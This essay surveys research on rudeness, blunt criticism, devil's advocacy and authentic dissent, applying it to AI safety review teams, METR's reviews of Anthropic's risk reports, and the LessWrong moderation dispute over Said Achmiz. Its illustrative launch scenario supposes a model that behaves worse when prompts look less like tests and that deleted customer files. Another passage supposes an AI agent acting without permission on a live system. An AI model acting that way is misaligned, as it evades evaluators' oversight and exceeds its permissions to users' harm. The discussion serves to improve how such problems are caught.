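Porath and Erez (2009), in *Overlooked but not untouched*, found that people who only witnessed rudeness also performed worse and became less helpful. The effect was weaker when the witness and the victim were competing for something scarce. A hostile forum thread might have two participants and several hundred readers, so even a small effect on each reader could add up to more than the effect on the person targeted.

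These experiments are not fully independent, because Amir Erez, a management researcher at the University of Florida, is an author of nearly all of them, apart from those by Katz and by Johnson. In a University of Florida article, he said that people "could be dying because somebody insulted the surgeon", which goes well beyond what experiments with mannequins can establish. Katz and colleagues found a similar effect independently, so the whole pattern is unlikely to come from one group's methods.

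### When a leader's anger helps

The insults in the medical experiments contained no information about what anyone was doing wrong. Riskin and colleagues deliberately made the expert's remarks unrelated to the team's performance. But the hostile message about the crashed runs contains a correct and important fact. The medical experiments therefore can't rule out that anger about the work is useful.

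For *Leadership in the Locker Room*, Staw, DeCelles and de Goey (2019) collected recordings of 304 half-time speeches to 23 high-school and college basketball teams and had coders rate how unpleasant the coach's emotions were. Up to a point, the more displeasure the coach showed, the better the team did against its opponents in the second half. At the most extreme levels, more displeasure went with worse performance.

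Coaches are probably angriest when a team has played below its usual standard, and such a team would tend to improve anyway. The pattern also held for teams that were ahead at half-time, but those teams may still have been playing below their standard. The bigger problem with applying this to AI safety is that basketball players already know what they should be doing. A furious coach can get them to run harder, and an irritable manager might get an evaluation team through a tedious pile of transcripts faster. But finding a fault that nobody suspects depends less on effort than on willingness to doubt the obvious answer, which the anchoring experiments suggest agitation reduces.

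Van Kleef and colleagues (2009) found a more relevant exception in *Searing Sentiment or Cold Calculation?*. Four-person teams worked on a joint task and got feedback from a leader who appeared either angry or happy. Teams whose members had a strong desire to understand things thoroughly did better with the angry leader, while teams with less of that desire did better with the happy one. The researchers argue that the first kind of team infers from the anger that its work isn't good enough, while the second mostly reacts to the unpleasantness.

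Safety researchers probably resemble the first kind. People who choose to spend months working out whether a test really measures deception presumably like to understand things thoroughly, and many would say they want to know when their work is bad. Achmiz's defenders on LessWrong could reasonably cite this experiment.

There are three problems with relying on this evidence. A researcher who reads in the blunt message that the 2% figure is wrong and the conclusion has to change already knows that the work isn't good enough, so anger adds much less than it did in the experiment, where the leader's mood was one of the few clues to how the team was doing. The teams were also temporary, so nobody had to decide whether to bring that leader bad news the following month. Finally, personality seems to matter in other ways. In a 2010 paper, Van Kleef and colleagues found that anger helped teams of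 less agreeable people and harmed teams of more agreeable ones, and a laboratory that hires for curiosity will employ many people of both kinds.

None of the studies here gave everyone the same accurate criticism, with contempt added for half of them, and then counted how many further faults they found. A laboratory could run this experiment fairly cheaply by planting several faults in a practice evaluation and sending volunteers either a blunt or a hostile message about the first one.

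### Arguments about the work and arguments about people

Research on team conflict covers much longer periods than the simulations, because researchers ask members of real teams how much they disagree. They hoped to find that task conflict improved performance even if relationship conflict made it worse. Three large meta-analyses have tested this. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that both kinds were associated with worse performance. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), with many more studies, found no overall association between task conflict and performance. The newest and largest, *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025), pooled 268 samples and found a small negative association.

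| Meta-analysis | Task conflict and performance | Relationship conflict and performance |
|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | −.23 | −.22 |
| De Wit and colleagues | −.01 | −.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | −.09 | −.28 |

The average correlation of −.09 between task conflict and performance is tiny, but Yuan and colleagues estimated that the true correlation varies between settings with a standard deviation of .30. If these correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict would go with better performance in roughly 38% of settings. The same calculation gives about 14% for relationship conflict.

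Task conflict did more harm in samples where teams that disagreed about the work also tended to dislike each other, and this was one of the clearest differences between settings. Yuan and colleagues suggest that members of such teams may take an ordinary objection as a personal attack and miss its content. Contempt also encourages people to miss the content of an objection, though in that case they are right to see a personal attack.

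*Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams* (Bradley et al., 2012) offers the most encouraging evidence for frank argument without hostility. It studied 117 student project teams and found that task conflict was associated with better performance when psychological safety was high. This fits the civil camp's claim that people can make use of disagreement once they aren't worried about the consequences for themselves. It also fits the blunt camp's claim that disagreement is valuable, and that a safe team with nothing to argue about benefits less from its safety.

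All of this research has trouble separating cause from effect. A failing project gives people more to argue about, and members of a successful team may remember the same argument as a good discussion. Studies that asked about debates and discussions found more favourable results than studies that asked about conflict and disagreement. Task conflict also looked worse in ratings by the team's own members than in outside measures.

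The meta-analyses also don't count errors. Most measures of performance are based largely on finishing the work, so an objection that delays a report by three days lowers measured performance even when it stops a false safety claim. Task conflict did the most harm to general effectiveness and to teams doing production and service work, so the −.09 figure is probably too pessimistic for a group checking evaluations. But Yuan and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from task conflict on any measure of performance, including the quality of decisions.

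### Slow work and written comments

The medical simulations lasted minutes, and if a doctor lost track for thirty seconds, the patient could die. Most safety research gives people time to recover. An engineer who gets a hostile comment in the morning can go for a walk and read the script properly in the afternoon. Written comments also leave out the raised voice, and the reader can return to the facts in them after calming down.

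Goldman's doctoral research, *Rethinking Rudeness* (2025), tested written rudeness. In it, 411 working adults took part in an online experiment involving a rude workplace email, then did a working-memory task. The results contradicted earlier evidence that incivility harms performance. Rudeness may be less disruptive in an email than in speech. A rude email in an imaginary job may also not bother people much, because they will never work with the sender.

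How much the simulations should worry a laboratory therefore depends on how much checking people do while they are still rattled. In the opening section's table, the harsh culture in which fewer people stayed silent loses its lead over the soft one if noticing falls by about 14%. In the experiment by Katz and colleagues, the pass rate fell from 91% to 64%, a relative drop of about 30%. Suppose that noticing drops by the same proportion for anyone who has recently met with hostility, and not at all for anyone else. If *s* is the share of checking that people do in that state, the lead disappears when

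$$0.30 \times s > 0.14, \quad \text{or} \quad s > 47\%$$

One nasty exchange a month would leave a team far below this level, but a team where somebody is contemptuous most mornings might reach it if the effect lasts all day, as it seemed to in the second neonatal experiment.

Rudeness can also make people less willing to help a colleague, and time helps less with this than with distraction. Distraction passes, but someone who has become less willing to help may feel the same way days later. Of the findings from the simulations, reduced sharing is probably the most likely to carry over to research teams. It would also be the hardest to notice there, because nobody can see a written comment that a colleague decided not to add, whereas people in an emergency room can see that a nurse is present and hasn't mentioned the blood pressure.

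Some safety work resembles the simulations. If an AI agent is acting without permission on a live system, the people responding have to work out what it is doing within minutes, from partial information, and their first explanation may well be wrong. The same is true to a lesser extent of the last hours before a release. A lead who is angry with someone about missing logs would do better to ask everyone on the call what they have seen that doesn't fit the current explanation, and save the criticism for the post-mortem.

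## Whether an assigned critic can replace a real dissenter

When a lead asks a team what doesn't fit the current explanation, sometimes nobody answers because everyone sincerely agrees with it. Some organisations therefore give one person the job of disagreeing. If an assigned critic worked as well as real opposition, a laboratory could have frank criticism with much less bad feeling.

### What an appointed critic adds

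Early experiments mostly compared devil's advocacy with an "expert-based" approach, in which decision-makers receive a planner's recommendation that nobody challenges. A devil's advocate attacks the recommendation and its assumptions before anyone decides. Researchers often tested a third method, dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides debate.

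Charles Schwenk pooled these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. In an experiment by Valacich and Schwenk (1995, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*), groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem, and chose a better one, than groups using either of the other methods. This modestly supports letting people criticise a plan without offering an alternative, since the devil's advocates had no rival plan to propose.

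Some of those groups worked by computer rather than face to face. They considered more solutions and were happier with the process, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where much criticism is in written comments.

An unchallenged expert is a weak comparison, because almost any discussion might be better than none. In 1986, David Schweiger and colleagues made a harder comparison, testing devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry against consensus, in which members discuss a problem until they find a decision that everyone can support. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, but the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

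Assigned criticism still causes some friction. People in the Schweiger experiment knew the researchers had arranged the arguments, but still enjoyed them less than consensus discussions. A laboratory that chose its review process by asking staff which meetings they liked would probably choose consensus and get worse recommendations.

It is also unclear why the assigned critics helped. An organisation that appoints one also sets aside time for objections and makes sure that somebody reads the plan closely. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept that these techniques improve decisions but note that the added structure, rather than the dissent, could be responsible. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes that an assigned critic has the same effect as a real dissenter, though not to a manager who only wants better reports.

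### What real disagreement adds

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is probably the best-known sceptic of devil's advocates. In the first of two studies from 2001, she and her colleagues compared people who heard a devil's advocate with people who heard someone sincerely defend a minority view. The devil's advocate mostly prompted listeners to think of more arguments for what they already believed. If this happened in the invented evaluation, the team would leave the meeting with more reasons to trust its 2% figure, feeling that it had considered the other side.

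Participants in that study didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. In a second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) used three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position they had to argue, one known to disagree with it, and one whose views were unknown. They also looked at the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, as well as their thoughts. A sincere dissenter with no assigned role did better than all three.

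Surprisingly, the devil's advocate who believed the criticism also did worse. Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the power of dissent comes from the dissenter's beliefs, and compared the experience to "a smack on the head". Belief can't be the whole explanation if listeners knew that an advocate believed the objection and it still had less effect. Perhaps they discount anything a person says on assignment, because that person would have had to say it whether or not they believed it.

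These results concern how people think when they meet a dissenting view. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that they may not apply to a group that has to reach one decision through argument. Two other experiments are closer to that situation.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others they split two against one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they have settled on, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because members who disagree are less sure they are right.

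The same bias would matter a great deal in an evaluation team, where somebody has to decide which of several hundred logs to open. A team that is sure the model is safe has little reason to open the ones marked as passes.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, in which groups persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it. Groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. They escalated less when members really disagreed and the group also used a devil's advocate.

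This result need not contradict Nemeth's finding that sincere dissenters did better without the role. In her experiment the role replaced unprompted dissent, while here it was added to an existing disagreement. Someone outvoted on the first decision may have stopped objecting by the fourth, and a formal role could keep the objection on the agenda. A laboratory that has spent a year on a failing safety method faces much the same problem.

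### Three reviewers and three warnings

Disagreement could be especially useful in a hidden profile, where each person holds a different part of the answer. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe are deciding whether a model is ready to launch. All three know that it passed the standard safety tests and that a team hired to attack it found nothing serious. Each also knows one worrying fact:

- Ana knows that the tests were on a version from before the last round of training.
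- Ben knows that the model behaved worse when a prompt looked less like a test.
- Chloe knows that the model deleted some files in a customer trial and nobody found out why.

Suppose also that each of them starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the model is ready, that a reassuring fact triples the odds and that a warning divides them by three. (These numbers are invented, and they treat the facts as independent.) The odds are then

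$$\text{alone: } 3 \times \frac{3^2}{3} = 9, \qquad \text{together: } 3 \times \frac{3^2}{3^3} = 1$$

Each reviewer alone is 90% confident and votes to launch. With all the facts, they would be only 50% confident, and even that is probably too high, because Ana's fact makes the first reassurance nearly worthless. Their unanimous vote mostly counts the same two reassuring facts three times, though it looks like three independent opinions.

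Nobody in this example is frightened or rude, but the three reviewers may still not tell each other what they know. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe two obstacles. Groups often compare preferences before they compare facts, and if three people in a row say "launch", the discussion ends. When groups do discuss the facts, they spend more time on those everyone already knows. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of mentioning any given fact, a reassurance all three know will come up 87.5% of the time, but a warning only one knows will come up 50% of the time. All three warnings will come up in one meeting out of eight. People also tend to mention facts that support their own preference, which makes the warnings even less likely to come up.

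If the lead makes Ben the devil's advocate, he will certainly mention his own warning. He doesn't know the other two, but he can keep the discussion going long enough for Ana and Chloe to remember theirs.

### Choosing a pilot

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether real disagreement helps with this problem. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose a long-haul airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad.

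The researchers divided the facts among the students so that C looked worse. Each student read three good and three bad points about C, but four good and two bad points about each rival. In earlier tests of the material, 87% of students chose C when they had all the facts, and 11% did when they had only a partial set.

Each student picked a candidate alone and handed back their papers. The researchers then grouped the students by their choices, except in a control condition where every member had received all the facts.

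| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three members favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and none favoured C | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Unanimous groups talked for about 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts. One unanimous group mentioned no facts; its members compared preferences and chose the candidate they all liked. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. The longer discussions brought out more about C, which accounted for most of the benefit. Groups did about equally well whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three wanted different candidates.

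When nobody favoured C, about 11 more minutes of discussion was associated with a 19-percentage-point rise in the chance of choosing correctly, or roughly an hour of extra discussion for each additional correct choice. When one member did favour C, each additional correct choice took about 20 extra minutes. Either would be a small amount of time to add to a decision to launch a model.

The benefit of mistaken dissent is less certain than the table suggests. The gap between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced this kind of experiment, found in 1985 that disagreement did not help. Their groups solved the problem 12% of the time when the researchers tried to create opposing factions and 24% when they didn't. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the attempt to create factions worked poorly.

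The 62% figure has its own problem, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign students to favour C. Those who saw C's merits from a partial set of facts may have been better judges or better at arguing.

Real launch teams would probably find the task harder, because the students knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them held facts the others lacked. Even so, 38% of the groups with a member who favoured C chose somebody else.

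If mistaken dissent does help, an organisation shouldn't judge its critics only by how often they are right. A researcher who wrongly suspects that a model is hiding its abilities might lead colleagues to reopen the logs and find the crashed runs. Nemeth similarly told Schlitz that one challenge to a majority frees other people to think, even when the challenger is wrong.

### Why both sets of results can be right

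The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they compared different things and measured different outcomes:

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | Devil's advocate or rival plan against consensus | Quality of recommendations | Devil's advocate and rival plan |
| Valacich and Schwenk | Devil's advocate against rival plan and expert advice | Solutions considered, quality of the choice | Devil's advocate |
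| Nemeth and colleagues, second study | Sincere dissenter against three kinds of devil's advocate | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissenter |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement and devil's advocate | Bias in seeking information | Real disagreement |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Real disagreement and devil's advocate | Persistence with a losing choice | Both together |
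| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Real disagreement against unanimity | Finding the right answer | Real disagreement |

A devil's advocate is better than leaving a plan unchallenged, but usually not as good as a sincere dissenter. A laboratory can therefore assign critics when it has no real dissenters, but it shouldn't use assigned critics as a reason to ignore real ones. The biggest gap in the evidence is that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues didn't include a devil's advocate, so we don't know whether an assigned critic might also have kept the unanimous groups talking for another ten minutes.

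None of these experiments varied tone, and the real dissenters may have been gentler or harsher than the devil's advocates. The results are about who objects and why, so they don't favour either civil or blunt criticism. When disagreement is real, an argument about the work can turn personal, which research on team conflict links to worse performance. An assigned role might reduce that risk, but these experiments didn't follow colleagues for long enough to find out.

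### Stress-testers inside a laboratory

Because Anthropic's stress-testers are free to agree with a report, their objections are more informative than a devil's advocate's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of draft safety reports contain a serious flaw. A devil's advocate objects to every draft, so the existence of an objection tells a busy executive nothing, and the chance of a flaw stays at 10%. Stress-testers who object to 80% of flawed drafts and 20% of sound ones are more useful:

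$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{object}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%, \qquad P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{approve}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 3\%$$

The executive should also read what the objection says, since a good devil's advocate can certainly find a real fault.

The hidden-profile research suggests that stress-testers also need access to the facts that the report leaves out. Someone who reads only the finished report is like a fourth reviewer who joins Ana, Ben and Chloe knowing just the two reassurances. Being hostile or sincere doesn't give that reviewer the missing warnings, which are in the logs and in other people's heads. Stress-testers might learn more from an hour with the engineer who ran the tests than from another day with the draft.

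Stress-testers may also share too many of the company's beliefs, since they chose to work there and depend on it for their pay. Some may sincerely doubt a particular safety argument, while none doubts that the company should be building the model. Nemeth told Schlitz that presidents choose cabinets with varied backgrounds but similar opinions, because they pick people for loyalty and ideology. A head of stress-testing could make the same mistake by hiring people from several academic fields who all already admire the company.

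Outside reviewers can provide a check, but they may pick up the insiders' assumptions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the stress-testing team's own review of that report. Sharing an internal review is a good way to pool what the two groups know, but it may also lead the second reviewer to look where the first one looked. As a simple precaution, the outsiders could write down their own main concerns before they open the internal review.

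Another way to get closer to real dissent is to commission a long critique. Nemeth told Schlitz that Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, does this after it has decided to buy a stock. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then has to defend them under questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as an organisation can get without a dissenter, because the work makes people take the other view seriously. Schlitz also asked how the practice affected the firm's performance, but Nemeth gave no results, so this is only a plausible idea.

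The experiments also suggest a cheap procedure for a launch meeting, though nobody seems to have tested it as a whole:

1. Before any discussion, each reviewer privately writes down a verdict and the most worrying fact that others may not know.
2. The lead circulates the facts first and the verdicts afterwards.
3. If anyone has voted against the launch, that person gets time to make the case and someone else has to answer it.
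4. If everyone has voted for it, the lead appoints a critic and gives them a few days and access to the logs.

The last step is worth taking even though everyone agrees and it may feel like a waste of time. Unanimous groups did worst in the pilot experiment because their members had no reason to keep talking.

### METR and the factor of two

Outside reviewers can disagree with a company without having to work there afterwards. In its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, METR disagreed with the company about a warning threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a company meets this threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI.

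In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic then added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

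In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Nobody had assigned METR to argue this, so the disagreement was real, though it was quite narrow because METR accepted the more important conclusion about risk.

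Anthropic's "not yet" was defensible as a best guess. METR published a separate assessment of the acceleration on the same day, and most of the team thought that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little. The August sentence was a problem because it gave the public a plain "no" when the company's private report said "possibly".

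METR had raised a related point in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It wrote that Anthropic's argument in the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR recommended that it report other evidence that would give earlier warning. By August, the private report contained numbers from which METR could calculate its figure of 1.97. Anthropic may have had its own reasons to collect them, but this is at least consistent with a critic gradually getting better evidence to argue about.

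Anthropic's replies were friendly, and it did not change the August wording. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had now met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote to a UK parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with the conclusions of METR's acceleration assessment. Anthropic did not say in any of these statements whether the July models had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the threshold had been crossed by the time she wrote in November.

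The timing and the redactions limited what this disagreement could achieve. It became public 16 weeks after the date it was about, which is a long time if models are improving twice as fast as they used to. METR said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and declined to give the committee the full version. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which a colleague inside Anthropic could check.

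METR's terms varied a good deal even within that autumn:

| METR's work | What it drew on | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Use of the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section | The internal report only | Could veto publication or redact anything |
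| Review of the August report's automated R&D section | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had |

METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that the first of these was an unpaid agreement. For the second, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback didn't change any of their conclusions. That is reassuring about one review, but a company that can veto a text may still influence it without using the veto, because reviewers want to publish and to get access again.

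Uninvited critics don't have that problem. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety, publicly listed nine things that made him doubt what Anthropic stood for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the long reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that something would be wrong if a company of its size weren't "harshly criticized basically every day". Amodei disagreed with the thrust of the criticism but, by Mowshowitz's summary, accepted that the company could have handled three of the nine better: a letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill.

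All three were about Anthropic's statements to Congress or the public, which an outsider can judge from the text. Calvin was free to ask whether the company's whole strategy made sense, which a review of one section of a risk report doesn't cover. But he couldn't have calculated the 1.97 because he had no access to the private report. Employees may have both the access and doubts about the strategy, but they have more to lose by voicing them.

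## Who stops contributing when criticism is harsh

People who write for a research forum in the evenings, unpaid, can stop at any time, whereas a chief executive can't stop running a company because someone has published complaints about it. Harsh criticism might improve the posts that people publish but reduce their number, and it might also change who writes them.

Suppose that criticism makes the average post more valuable by a fraction *g*, but drives away a fraction *d* of posts, which would have been *k* times as valuable as the average. The forum gains when

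$$(1+g)(1-kd) > 1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad d < \frac{g}{k(1+g)}$$

If *g* is 10% (an invented figure), the forum can lose about 9% of ordinary posts without being worse off. That limit falls to 4.5% if the missing posts would have been twice as good as the rest, and rises to 18% if they would have been half as good. Whether the loss matters therefore depends on how good the missing posts would have been, as well as on how many authors leave.

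### Sneering and mutual praise

The AI safety community's biggest argument about harsh criticism concerns Said Achmiz, the critic whom Zack M. Davis defended. Habryka, LessWrong's chief moderator, banned Achmiz for three years in 2025. Habryka (2025) wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for about seven years trying to get Achmiz to comment differently.

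Habryka feared two kinds of decline. In the "sneer attractor", critics never quite say what is wrong with an idea. Each reader fills in a different complaint, so everyone seems to agree. He expected a forum like this to die quietly as people stopped posting new ideas. In the "LinkedIn attractor", people praise each other and keep disputes private because they all benefit from protecting one another's reputations. This harms outsiders trying to work out whom to trust. He gave the example of doctors who band together to block a trial comparing their effectiveness.

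Habryka thought Achmiz helped to protect LessWrong from mutual praise but pushed it towards sneering, which worried him more. In his account, a typical thread went like this:

1. Achmiz posts a comment that reads like an accusation, or asks an innocent-looking question that will make the author seem negligent if it goes unanswered.
2. The author writes a long reply.
3. Achmiz dismisses the reply as inadequate or confused, or as proof of his point.
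4. The author explains further, while Achmiz keeps implying that the failure to answer properly confirms his judgement.
5. Someone asks what standard he is judging the author by, and he says that he is only discussing the subject.
6. The author gives up, feeling that many people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

Sometimes the author complained to the moderators, and the post ended up with more than a hundred comments about Achmiz and whether a forum should ever ban anyone.

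Habryka worried that a determined critic could overwhelm authors, because he guessed that a reply good enough to satisfy readers takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment. The critic can also leave at any point without losing face, while the author usually feels obliged to answer.

Authors were probably put off more by the prospect of an unpleasant evening than by the time a reply would take. Achmiz had written over 4,500 comments by the time of the ban. If one in five asked an author for something and took five minutes to write (both guesses), full answers would have taken about 375 hours, spread over fifteen years and many authors. Habryka's own figures suggest that he spent up to 700 hours on the problem.

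Achmiz was blunt and persistent, but he avoided open insults. Habryka objected to contempt that he thought Achmiz implied and then denied. He argued that moderators should punish veiled aggression more severely than open aggression because they catch it less often, just as fines must be larger to deter crimes that usually go undetected. That reasoning works only if moderators can tell who is guilty. Here the evidence was what readers inferred from a comment, so a harsher penalty would also punish people whose questions were sincere.

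Another moderator, Raymond Arnold, had described the difficulty in 2023. If moderators act on behaviour that scores 3 out of 10 for badness, someone who keeps scoring 2.5 never quite gives them a reason to act, though the harm adds up. Habryka counted about 190,000 words across four of the long threads that grew out of Achmiz's comments or concerned his conduct. Achmiz replied that the moderators always started such threads and largely kept them going.

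### Was Achmiz right about the yeast?

Davis complains that Habryka described how Achmiz's comments made people feel and ignored whether they were correct. One of Habryka's main examples involved a 2018 post by Benjamin Hoffman that used an explanation of yeast to discuss a way of teaching. Achmiz quoted two passages that seemed to conflict and added only "Hm." When Hoffman later claimed that the post would enable a reader to make hard cider from apples, Achmiz cited cider-making instructions that said naive methods produce poor results.

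Habryka presented these comments as dismissals and insinuations, without discussing whether the cider would have been good. He also wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much intellectual work in the rest of the thread. Achmiz counted more than a dozen further comments he had written there, totalling almost 6,000 words, and Davis found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time. Achmiz and Davis are clearly right on this point.

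A correct criticism can still drive an author away. According to Habryka, Hoffman left the thread frustrated and intended to delete any similar threads in future. The opening comment, "Hm.", was vague rather than blunt, and Hoffman had to work out an objection that the commenter could have stated in one plain sentence.

Achmiz suggested a useful test of whether his questions wasted people's time. Someone could look up every comment in which he asked for examples and count how often anyone easily supplied them. If authors usually couldn't, the questions exposed a real weakness. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

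### Which authors did he drive away?

Habryka wrote in a footnote that "many top authors" had named Achmiz as a top reason for not posting or commenting. Shortly before the ban, he had guessed that more than half of the authors with over ten posts that Achmiz had commented on felt this way. He listed several, including Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, and said there were dozens of others.

Davis asked Alexander directly and searched for what other authors had written. The public statements were more mixed than Habryka's description:

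| Author | What they said about Achmiz | Did they say they posted less because of him? |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong to avoid having him in the discussion | Yes |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if he left | No |
| DirectedEvolution | Called him one of three users who made the site worse for them, but opposed site-wide bans for causing discomfort | No |
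| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions very off-putting in 2023, but had liked some of his comments by 2024 | No |
| Scott Alexander | Couldn't remember any personal experience of him | No |
| Jacob Falkovich | Came to see his disagreeableness as a positive | No |

Achmiz had said that there were no confirmed examples of a top author avoiding the site because of him. Habryka then spent twenty minutes finding a comment in which Sabien had told Achmiz that the essay was elsewhere "because of you, specifically". Achmiz accepted the example but defended asking for it, saying that an administrator who is banning someone should have to prove his claims. Habryka thought Achmiz had known the answer and was wasting his time.

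In *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?*, Sting (2025) looked for authors with more than 5,000 karma, the score LessWrong users earn from votes. Among the comments on the ban, Sting found three such authors who described unpleasant or mixed experiences with Achmiz and four who valued him or regretted the ban. Sting found no top author who had left because of him, but excluded Sabien because Habryka had said that conflict played no substantial role in Sabien's decision. Sting acknowledged that people who had left for good wouldn't have been there to comment.

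The best evidence of losses is Arnold's 2023 tally of complaints he could recall from seven users outside the moderation team, each with more than 2,000 karma. One said Achmiz was the reason they had left, and three or four others said they participated less because of behaviour like his. Outsiders can't check these private complaints, and Davis argues that they deserve less trust because Habryka had been wrong about Alexander and Falkovich. (Alexander later said he didn't remember what they might have discussed in 2019 and basically trusted Habryka.) But Arnold's tally is more modest than Habryka's list and seems believable. It suggests that the site lost one or two authors and some of the output of several more because of Achmiz, which is far less than half of its regular authors.

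It is also hard to say how much one critic is responsible when someone leaves. One former reader, who had been afraid of Achmiz, guessed that he accounted for about an eighth of their decision to drift away, and that most of the rest was the effort of learning the forum's ideas. In *sunwillrise's shortform*, the user sunwillrise listed well-known authors who now post rarely or not at all, and suspected that Achmiz had contributed "at least a bit" to pushing away something the site was missing. Many small contributions like these could add up to a large loss without anyone naming him as the reason.

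Habryka said that he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen the effects himself. Davis replied that if one commenter threatened the whole site, authors should be expected to complain, so a lack of complaints would be evidence against that theory.

### Blocks, limits and bans

LessWrong users with enough karma could already block Achmiz from commenting on their posts, and eight had done so. Davis thinks this should have settled the matter. Habryka replied that Achmiz had made blocking socially risky by claiming that anyone who did it was acting in bad faith. Achmiz denies calling for anyone to be censured. Davis reviewed the comments at issue and found them reasonable. One was a note that Achmiz could no longer reply to a discussion he had been part of.

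Blocking can hurt readers, because an author can use it on the one critic who has noticed a mistake. Achmiz instead proposed an "ignore" function that would hide his comments only from people who ignored him. That would keep the criticism available to other readers, but wouldn't help an author who worries about what those readers will think if a question goes unanswered. He also suggested separate sections of the site with different expectations of rigour, and explicit rules against particular kinds of comment.

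In 2023 the moderators had limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka thought Achmiz behaved better for a few months afterwards and then went back to his old habits. Gloor's change of mind dates from roughly this period, which is weak evidence that the limit helped. Arnold had thought that Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post were usually worthwhile and that the harm came from long arguments. If so, a permanent limit might have kept most of the benefit.

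Davis argues that a forum that bans its most demanding critic will attract people who care less about being right, because those who do care want others to criticise them. Alicorn, an author with 30,000 karma, was "disappointed and dismayed" by the ban, and at least one regular commenter announced they were quitting in protest. Critics may be easy to discourage because they gain so little from a comment that refutes a bad post, which disappears with the post, whereas people can read a good post for years.

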